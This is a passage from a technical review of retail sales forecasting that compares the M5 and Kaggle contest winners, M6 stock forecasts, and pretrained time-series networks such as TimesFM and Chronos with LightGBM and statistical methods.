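| Favorita, 2018 | about 210,000 products in stores, daily | boosted trees and neural networks | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Recruit Restaurant, 2018 | 821 restaurants, daily | boosted trees and neural networks | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The matching figures for M5 are 0.61 and 0.68. Each contest used its own error measure, so small differences between rows are not meaningful. Bojer and Meldgaard did not run exponential smoothing because the data had gaps. In M5, exponential smoothing had an error about a fifth lower than the seasonal naive forecast's, so the table overstates how far the winners were ahead of good statistical methods.

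All six winners averaged several models and learned from many series at once. But the winner of the 2014 contest, which also used Walmart's sales, learned across series only while preparing the data. For each department, he extracted the seasonal and holiday patterns that the stores had in common and removed the rest as noise. He then forecast each cleaned series separately with exponential smoothing, ARIMA and simpler methods. Exponential smoothing on the cleaned data would have won on its own. The third-placed entry averaged the two nearest weeks of the previous year, after lining up the holidays and adjusting for growth, and was only 4% worse than the winner.

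The 2014 contest resembles level 9 of M5, store and department sales, where Im's trees were 21% better than ES_bu. But XGBoost, the first successful software for boosted trees, came out after the 2014 contest, and contestants then had no product-level sales to train on, unlike those in M5 in 2020. They did have data on temperature, fuel prices, unemployment and price markdowns, but the top two teams used none of it. Bojer and Meldgaard accept that nobody can say whether statistical methods would still win the two Walmart contests today.

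Machine learning's lead over statistical entries varied across the four later contests. At Rossmann, a drugstore chain, the best entry to use classical methods came 26th, and the winner beat it by 11%. That entry used boosted trees to correct the errors of exponential smoothing and ARIMA. In the Wikipedia contest, neural networks took six of the top eight places, but an entry built on Kalman filters and moving medians came eighth, about 6% behind the winner. In the restaurant contest, a Kalman filter was 2.4% behind the winner. Bojer and Meldgaard found no simple methods near the top of the Favorita contest, but they could review only the methods that contestants chose to describe on the forums.

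They conclude that machine learning does better when the series are detailed, have many zeros and come with relevant outside information. M5's data fit this description, but the contests are not independent tests. Favorita's contestants borrowed their inputs from the Rossmann winner and their network designs from the Wikipedia contest, and M5's contestants could learn from all of these contests.

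### Nine predictions for M5

Bojer and Meldgaard also published nine predictions before M5 ended, which makes their explanation easier to test than one fitted to the results afterwards.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The series would resemble Favorita's | Mostly: nearly all Favorita series have M5 series near them on the map, but the mix differs |
| The winner would train across series, and local models would trail | Correct |
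| Product groupings would widen the lead of global models beyond that in M4 | Unclear: the winner's lead over the main benchmark grew from about 10% to 22%, but prices and events may explain it |
| Trees and networks would both beat the benchmarks, for averages and for uncertainty | Correct, though trees did so more often |
| Teams would forecast uncertainty by training on the quantile loss or predicting distributions | Partly: the third-placed team multiplied a point forecast by fixed factors |
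| Ensembles would lead, and would contain both trees and networks | Half correct: the top three averaged several models, but none averaged trees with networks |
| Leading teams would test on held-out periods | Correct, except that Lahoud used random days |
| Inputs known in advance would improve accuracy | Correct for totals, but not for single products in the organisers' benchmarks |
| Teams would invent new ways to use the hierarchy | Mostly wrong: Anderer did, but most leading teams added up product forecasts |

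The predictions held up well on which models would win but were wrong about how elaborate the winning entries would be. Im's plain average of tree models was simpler than the mixture of trees and neural networks that had won the Favorita contest.

A global tree model also won VN2, a contest held after M5 in which entrants placed weekly orders that took two weeks to arrive, and paid for both lost sales and unsold stock. *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), the winner's report, describes one CatBoost model trained on all the series, followed by a rule that turns forecasts into orders. According to the report, a product that runs out records low sales, so a model trained on recorded sales will forecast too little demand, especially for fast sellers. M5 could not penalise this bias because it scored entries against recorded sales.

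### Data unlike shop sales

The winning hybrid and the runner-up in the M4 competition were both trained across series that came from unrelated sources and covered different dates. A global model can therefore work even when its series do not move together.

Bojer and Meldgaard note that statistical methods won some of the electricity demand contests in the Global Energy Forecasting Competitions of 2014 and 2017. Electricity demand has a strong seasonal pattern and depends heavily on temperature, in a way that forecasters understand well. Machine learning did better on wind and solar power, which are noisier and less closely related to the available inputs.

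M6, which ran from March 2022 to early 2023, was a much harder test. Its data were the prices of 50 American stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like shares. Every four weeks, teams estimated the probability that each asset's return would fall in the lowest fifth of the 100, the next fifth, and so on. The score for one asset was

$$\text{RPS}=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{j}q_k-\sum_{k=1}^{j}f_k\right)^2$$

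where $f_k$ is the probability the team gave to group $k$, and $q_k$ is 1 for the group where the asset ended up and 0 for the others. Lower is better. The benchmark gave every group a probability of 0.2. It scores 0.24 on an asset that ends in the top or bottom group, 0.12 on one in the second or fourth, and 0.08 on one in the middle, so its average is always 0.16. A team that picked one group at random for each asset and gave it a probability of 1 would average 0.32.

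*The M6 forecasting competition* reports that only 38 of the 163 teams that entered at the start beat this benchmark, and only three did so in all twelve rounds. Eleven teams beat both this benchmark and a matching one for investment returns, but none of them improved on the accuracy of equal probabilities by more than 2.2%. Even the 38 teams that beat this benchmark were overconfident. When they gave an asset a probability well above 0.3 of landing in a group, it landed there less often than they had estimated.

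Neither family of methods had a visible advantage. Among the most accurate fifth of the teams, 14 used machine learning, sometimes together with time-series methods, 12 used only time-series methods and three relied on judgement. The other five did not describe their methods clearly enough to classify. Among the top 5%, four used time-series methods and three used machine learning. The organisers do not report how many of all the teams used each approach, so these counts do not give success rates.

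As in M5, averaging forecasts helped. The average of all the teams' forecasts beat the benchmark, although most individual teams did not. Teams' forecast accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their investment results (correlation 0.04).

The M6 result fits the theory that market prices already reflect what investors know. Teams could use any data, including news and company accounts, but so could every investor. By contrast, Walmart's Saturday sales peak does not disappear when forecasters know about it.

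### When to expect the M5 result

Global machine-learning models beat the best statistical method by a large margin in M5. The other evidence suggests that such a lead depends on having many related series, long histories, and informative inputs that the forecaster knows in advance.

The number of series matters, but it need not be huge. The tree model forecast poorly when trained on Walmart's company total alone, while about a thousand stores were enough at Rossmann.

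Long histories seem to matter less than one might expect. The Favorita winner had 55 months of data but trained on only the last one, three or five months, because older data made forecasts for held-out days less accurate. The forecasts covered only 16 days, so yearly patterns may have been less important. Forecasting annual events, however, takes several years of data. The restaurant contest had 15 months, with only one earlier example of Golden Week, a Japanese holiday period that fell in the test window. Some contestants treated its holidays as Saturdays and the days before and after as Fridays and Mondays, which generally made their forecasts much better.

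There is less evidence about new products, because several studies that reuse the M5 data drop short series. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), for example, keeps daily series only if they have more than two years of sales, and weekly series only if they have more than three.

Missing information about the forecast period weakens the M5 result most, at least for tree models. Statistical methods won the two Kaggle contests where the extra data proved nearly useless. In the Stormy Weather contest, contestants had the actual weather for the days they were forecasting, and it hardly helped. The winners' errors were smallest relative to the naive forecasts in the Rossmann and Favorita contests, where contestants knew about promotions in advance. The simplified copy of Im's tree model, which apparently lacked prices, also failed to beat exponential smoothing on single products.

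This evidence is inconclusive, because the two contests that statistical methods won were also the oldest, and one had only 255 series. The Wikipedia contest is a partial exception, since neural networks won it without useful outside inputs. But the networks had 145,000 series to learn from, and their lead over the best statistical entry was about 6%, compared with 22% in M5.

An M5-style system would be a poor fit for a chain that runs frequent promotions but doesn't record them in a usable form. The promotions would make sales jump, and a tree model without promotion data could predict those jumps no better than exponential smoothing.

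## Whether pretrained networks can replace models trained on the sales data

M5 competitors trained their trees and neural networks on Walmart's own sales. Pretrained forecasting models don't need training on the retailer's data. Their developers train one large network on billions of values from many sources and publish the weights. A retailer can then feed in a product's sales history and get a forecast without changing any weights, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting.

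### How a pretrained model forecasts a new series

*Foundation models for time series forecasting* (Achour, Bouher and colleagues, 2025) describes two prominent transformer designs, Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos, which represent sales differently.

TimesFM cuts a series into patches, which are runs of consecutive days, and converts each patch into a list of numbers. Its layers then combine the patches through a calculation that researchers call attention. For patch $i$, a layer takes a weighted average of the information $v_j$ from every patch up to and including $i$:

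$$z_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{l\le i}e^{\,q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt d}}$$

The layer calculates $q_i$ from patch $i$ and $k_j$ from patch $j$, each a list of $d$ numbers. The weights therefore change with the data, and the layer can give a large weight to a patch from last December when it processes one from this December.

During pretraining, the network predicts the next stretch of each series from the stretches before it, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) describes the latest version, TimesFM-3, which Google released on 31 August 2026. It has about 330 million weights, and its developers trained it on more than a trillion values from Wikipedia page views, Google search trends, a public collection of series and artificial data. That is more than 15,000 times as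 many values as M5 contains.

To forecast a milk product's sales from the last 512 days, TimesFM-3 rescales the history, cuts it into 16 patches of 32 days and outputs the whole forecast in one pass, in blocks of 64 days. It predicts nine quantiles for each day, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and uses the median as its point forecast.

Chronos treats forecasting as a language problem. It scales the sales values and replaces each one with a token that stands for a narrow range of values, from a fixed vocabulary of typically 4,096 tokens. If a product averages 4 units a day and sells 6 today, the scaled value might be 1.5, and Chronos uses the token whose range contains it. The network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Pretraining minimises $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigned to the token that came next.

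To forecast, Chronos samples a token from these probabilities, adds it to the history and repeats this for each future day, much as DeepAR does. Chronos-Bolt, a later version, outputs quantiles directly and runs faster.

Both networks are trained across many series, but without fine-tuning they forecast each product from its own history. They have to estimate the effect of a Saturday from one noisy series, whereas a tree model trained on Walmart's sales can estimate it from thousands of products.

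### Adding prices and promotions

The M5 winners' models had information about the coming month, such as events and prices, which past sales do not contain. TimesFM 2.5, a 2025 version with 200 million weights, can use such information through a regression outside the network. The software fits a linear formula that predicts sales from the planned inputs, and the network forecasts what the formula leaves unexplained:

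$$\hat y_t=\hat\beta\cdot x_t+\hat r_t$$

Here $x_t$ holds the inputs for day $t$, $\hat\beta$ their estimated effects and $\hat r_t$ the network's forecast of the remainder. If the formula adds 5 units for a promotion and the network forecasts 12 for the rest, the total forecast is 17 units. The formula learns the effects from the retailer's data, so this is no longer forecasting without any training.

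Newer models take these inputs directly into the network. TimesFM-3 alternates layers that apply attention along time with layers that apply it across series, so it can process a price series alongside the sales series. Mistral's Timestral, released in October 2026, also accepts known future inputs.

An extra input does not always help. When Ebrahim and colleagues gave TimesFM-3 the month of the year as an input for artificial monthly series with a seasonal pattern, its error rose in seven of eight tests.

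### Four retailers, nine data sets

Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026), in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, compared pretrained networks with models trained on the retailer's own data. They used public sales data from four sources:

- all 30,490 product-store series of M5
- weekly sales from Dominick's, a Chicago grocery chain, in six product categories that they treated as separate data sets
- Breakfast at the Frat, weekly sales of 55 breakfast items in 77 stores
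- daily sales from Favorita's ten busiest stores

The researchers forecast 28 days ahead on the daily data and eight weeks ahead on the weekly data, over four to six successive windows. The M5 windows ran from November 2015 to February 2016, so they included Thanksgiving and Christmas. Every model forecast individual products in individual stores, and the researchers added up the forecasts and scored them with WRMSSE.

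They tuned two models on each data set with the same search procedure. One was LightGBM, which used past sales, rolling averages, prices, promotions, the calendar and product labels. The other, which they call a world model, was a neural network that condenses a product's recent history into a list of numbers and updates the list one period at a time to account for the planned price and promotions.

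The Temporal Fusion Transformer, which applies attention to both the history and the plan, was trained on each retailer's data with untuned settings. TimesFM 2.5, Chronos-Bolt and Timestral were used as published. TimesFM received the last 512 periods of sales, and a second version also used the plan through the regression described above.

| Data | LightGBM | World model | Average of both | TimesFM with plan | TimesFM, sales only | Chronos-Bolt | Temporal Fusion Transformer | Seasonal naive |
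|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 | 0.697 | 0.709 | 0.658 | 0.982 | 0.964 | 1.184 | 1.155 | 1.146 |
| Favorita | 0.448 | 0.428 | 0.403 | 0.501 | 0.518 | 0.595 | 0.901 | 0.662 |
| Frat | 0.494 | 0.490 | 0.469 | 0.482 | 0.691 | 0.722 | 0.571 | 1.038 |
| Analgesics | 0.702 | 0.699 | 0.687 | 0.723 | 0.804 | 0.846 | 0.817 | 1.374 |
| Bottled juice | 0.581 | 0.575 | 0.551 | 0.673 | 0.791 | 0.802 | 0.741 | 1.279 |
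| Cheese | 0.532 | 0.502 | 0.477 | 0.612 | 0.727 | 0.765 | 0.600 | 1.187 |
| Frozen entrees | 0.338 | 0.357 | 0.332 | 0.476 | 0.529 | 0.569 | 0.457 | 0.677 |
| Soft drinks | 0.680 | 0.705 | 0.650 | 0.770 | 0.909 | 0.976 | 0.815 | 1.001 |
| Snacks | 0.778 | 0.893 | 0.790 | 0.855 | 1.079 | 2.316 | 0.959 | 1.399 |

A pretrained network beat LightGBM on only one data set, Frat, where TimesFM with the plan was 2% better. It was also slightly better than the world model there, but worse than the average of the two trained models. On the other eight data sets, its error was 3% to 41% higher than LightGBM's.

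The largest gap was on M5, where TimesFM did slightly better without the plan. On Frat, the plan cut TimesFM's error by 30%. Walmart's steady prices probably explain much of the difference, since removing the plan barely affected LightGBM's product-store forecasts on M5 but made them much worse on Frat.

Iyer and Dabbeeru also fitted exponential smoothing at every level and adjusted the forecasts so that they added up across levels. The best version used no prices, promotions or events and scored 0.945 on M5, slightly better than any pretrained network. TimesFM with the plan beat the best smoothing version, which the researchers picked after seeing the results, on six of the nine data sets.

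Timestral's scores varied most. With the plan, it scored 0.515 on Favorita, 1.038 on M5 and 13.892 on analgesics. The researchers had decided in advance to use the mean of its quantiles as the point forecast, and on the weekly data a few extreme upper quantiles pushed this mean far above actual sales. The result therefore partly reflects that choice.

The gap on M5 widened in a test of forecasts 364 days ahead. LightGBM scored 0.839 and the seasonal naive forecast 1.064, compared with 1.708 for TimesFM and 1.843 for Chronos. This test covered only two overlapping windows.

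The comparison gives the trained models an advantage, because the researchers made 1,029 search runs to tune them and none for the pretrained networks. Pretrained models avoid this search, which took 4,305 hours of machine time. The study also leaves out TimesFM-3 and Chronos-2, newer versions of the pretrained networks.

### Scores by level

Iyer and Dabbeeru published scores by level only for the two trained models and their average. The Dominick's figures below are plain averages over its six categories.

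| Data | LightGBM, store level and above | World model, store level and above | Average, store level and above | LightGBM, product levels | World model, product levels | Average, product levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 | 0.634 | 0.660 | 0.591 | 0.886 | 0.859 | 0.856 |
| Favorita | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.278 | 0.696 | 0.655 | 0.653 |
| Frat | 0.479 | 0.471 | 0.449 | 0.524 | 0.528 | 0.508 |
| Dominick's | 0.651 | 0.673 | 0.623 | 0.553 | 0.571 | 0.539 |

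In the M5 rows, as in the contest, trees were better for stores and higher levels of aggregation, and a network was better for single products. The average of the two was better than either alone in both cases.

Pretrained networks can still help when their forecasts are averaged with those of other models. For single products in single stores on M5, LightGBM scored 0.858 alone and 0.839 when averaged with TimesFM with the plan. Averaging LightGBM with the world model was only slightly better, at 0.836. A three-way average of LightGBM, the world model and TimesFM scored 0.832.

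But adding TimesFM to the other two raised the error over all twelve levels from 0.658 to 0.729, probably because its errors were correlated across products. Iyer and Dabbeeru did not use a pretrained network to forecast the store and department totals directly, whose weekly pattern is much easier to detect.

### Products missing from the training data

Zero-shot forecasting should be most useful for products that a trained model has not learned from. On five data sets, Iyer and Dabbeeru left a fifth of the products out of training, then gave the trained models only those products' recent sales. LightGBM's error rose by between 0.058 and 0.311, and it forecast as little as 66% of actual sales. Most of this came from the product label, because the model had learned nothing about the new products' labels. Without the label, its error rose by at most 0.061. The world model's error rose by at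 most 0.040.

A trained model can therefore handle such products without pretraining on other retailers' data. The researchers did not score the pretrained networks on the same fifth, so the test doesn't show which would do better. They also did not test products with no sales at all.

They also trained each model on its own data set combined with one or more of the others. This never lowered the error by more than 0.003, and adding Favorita to M5 raised LightGBM's error from 0.697 to 0.851. These results are weak evidence against pretraining, however, because adding a few data sets is very different from pretraining on a trillion values.

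### Predicting which days will have a sale

Most M5 products sell nothing on most days, so a retailer may want to know when the next sale will come. Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *When, Not How Much*, tested 12 pretrained models on this question with five data sets, including M5. From M5 they kept the 26,334 product-store series with no sales on at least 40% of days. Each method received 364 days of past sales, without prices or events, and ranked the next 64 days by how likely they were to have a sale.

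They scored the rankings by average precision. Suppose a method ranks four days, and sales occur on the days it placed first and third. The share of sale days among the days ranked so far is 1/1 at first place and 2/3 at third, with an average of 0.833. Random rankings of the same days average 0.681. Dividing the gain over chance by the largest possible gain gives a skill of

$$\frac{0.833-0.681}{1-0.681}\approx 0.48$$

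A random ranking has an expected skill of 0, and a perfect ranking has a skill of 1. The table shows the M5 results and how many of each method's eight highest-ranked days were sale days.

| Method | Trained on M5 sales | Skill | Sale days in the top eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | no | 0 | 2.87 |
| Average sales on the same weekday | no | 0.043 | 3.18 |
| Chronos-2 | no | 0.045 | 3.16 at most |
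| TimesFM-3 | no | 0.046 | 3.16 at most |
| LightGBM | yes | 0.064 | 3.22 |
| Logistic regression | yes | 0.068 | 3.24 |
| Linear formula on Chronos-2's internal numbers | yes | 0.076 | 3.27 |
| Perfect ranking | – | 1 | 7.37 |

Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3 did only slightly better than average sales by weekday. LightGBM and logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a sale from a weighted sum of past sales, did better than both pretrained networks. But all the differences are small in practice. The best method found only 0.4 more sale days in its eight top-ranked days than a random ranking did, so the timing of slow sellers' sales is mostly unpredictable from past sales alone.

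Using the median is part of the pretrained models' problem. If a product has a 1% chance of a sale on Tuesday and a 49% chance on Saturday, the median is zero on both days, so it can't be used to rank them. Schoess and von Wangenheim found that averaging the predicted quantiles improved the ranking for most of the models that report a median.

They also kept Chronos-2's weights fixed and trained a linear formula on the network's internal values, using actual M5 sale days. This gave the best ranking in the table. The same formula on a copy of Chronos-2 with random weights had a skill of only 0.015, so pretraining had produced useful information that was missing from the median forecast. Three of the six networks they tested this way beat both LightGBM and logistic regression on M5.

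The test had two opposing biases. The trained methods had an advantage over the pretrained networks because their training data included other products' sales on the test dates. But LightGBM was at a disadvantage because it used only raw daily sales, without the rolling averages, prices and calendar data that made it strong in M5.

### Artificial series with known patterns

Ebrahim and colleagues compared TimesFM-3 with statistical methods on 7,200 artificial series, so no model can have been pretrained on them. They generated the series from nine known processes, gave each method 24 to 200 past values per series, and forecast 12 steps ahead. For each of the 36 combinations of process and length, they divided every method's error by that of the best method.

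TimesFM-3's error was at most 1.31 times the best method's, compared with up to 2.22 times for ARIMA and 3.50 times for exponential smoothing. These two statistical methods did worst when the data covered only two seasonal cycles, too few for the software to fit a seasonal model. With four or more cycles of data from a seasonal ARIMA process, ARIMA's error was 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's.

This suggests that pretrained models are most useful for short histories. Achour and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on public data. A pretrained model needs no training data, so a forecaster can use nearly all of a short history to measure past errors and set uncertainty ranges. The average M5 product-store series is long by comparison, with more than 200 weekly cycles.

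One of the nine processes resembles a slow-selling product. Sales occur in 30% of periods and average 5 units when they do, so the mean is 1.5 and the median is 0. Forecasting zero every time gave a lower absolute error than TimesFM-3. On RMSSE, which M5 used, TimesFM-3's median forecast scored between 0.774 and 0.806 depending on the length of the history, worse than the plain average of past sales, which scored between 0.692 and 0.744. Averaging TimesFM-3's nine quantiles brought its score level with that of the plain average.

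The quantiles of past sales were also slightly more accurate than TimesFM-3's quantiles. This process has no weekly pattern and no link between one period and the next, which suits simple averages. Real shop sales have more patterns for a network to learn.

Ebrahim and colleagues also tested TimesFM-3 on real series. On 1,000 monthly series from M4, it did about as well as the entries that finished fifth to seventh. On 101 economic series with values published after its documented training data ends, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the classical methods.

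### Whether M5 was in the pretraining data

The M5 sales have been public since 2020, so a network's developers may have included them in pretraining. The network could then score well on M5 partly because it had trained on the same sales it was forecasting. Ebrahim and colleagues cite an earlier count of 401 data sets that researchers had used to test 22 pretrained models. Only about 6% of those data sets had never appeared in any model's training data.

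Schoess and von Wangenheim checked the documentation of the 12 models they tested:

| M5 in pretraining data | Models |
|---|---|
| Yes | TimesFM-2.5, Moirai-2.0, Moirai-MoE, TimeMoE, Timer |
| No, according to the developers | TimesFM-3, Chronos-2, Chronos-Bolt, TiRex, Sundial, Toto-2.0 |
| Not stated | Moirai-1.1 |

TimesFM 2.5 had therefore trained on M5 data before Iyer and Dabbeeru tested it, and its error was still 38% higher than LightGBM's. The documentation also lists Favorita. If this overlap helped the pretrained models, the true gap between them and models trained on the sales data would be larger than the measured one.

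In the test of sale days, the two best pretrained forecasts on M5 came from Moirai-2.0 and TimesFM-2.5, both of which were trained on M5 data. Training on M5 does not determine the ranking by itself, since Moirai-MoE and Timer were also trained on it and finished among the worst three.

A live benchmark avoids the problem by scoring forecasts of values that do not exist yet. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) runs one on 17 public data streams, including weather, river flow, shared bicycles, cryptocurrency prices and Wikipedia page views, and scores only the forecasts a model makes after joining. It reports a ranking of pretrained models that differs sharply from those on fixed benchmarks. Overlap between the models' training data and the fixed benchmarks could explain some of the difference, but so could the different data. None of the streams records shop sales, so the ranking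 is weak evidence about which model a retailer should use.

### Where each family leads now

Models trained on the retailer's own data still outperform pretrained networks on retail sales with prices and promotions. LightGBM is the strongest single model for M5's totals, and a trained network is slightly better for individual products. Averaging the two is the safest option in Iyer and Dabbeeru's tests. When only past sales are available, networks trained on the M5 series also do better than local statistical methods in the 2026 comparison that included TiDE.

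Statistical methods remain competitive with pretrained networks on M5. For slow sellers with no clear pattern, a product's past average and quantiles are as good as TimesFM-3's forecasts. The case for pretrained networks is strongest when a retailer has too little history to train a model, or when their forecasts for single products are averaged with those of other models. TimesFM-3's licence allows only non-commercial use, so a shop can't use it in its operations.

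None of these studies tests TimesFM-3 or Chronos-2 on all twelve M5 levels with prices and events. A better test would use a retailer's unpublished sales from after the pretrained networks' training data ends. It would compare LightGBM, a network trained on the retailer's sales, and exponential smoothing with each pretrained network in three forms: unchanged, with a small trained formula applied to its internal numbers, and with all its weights retrained on those sales. Every point forecast should be a mean, and the pretrained networks should forecast store and department totals both directly and by adding up their product forecasts.

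The test should cover a full year of 28-day windows and repeat the comparison with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 products, and with histories from two months to several years. Training a model on the retailer's own sales should become worthwhile somewhere between the smallest and largest of these data sets, and a retailer needs to know at what size.
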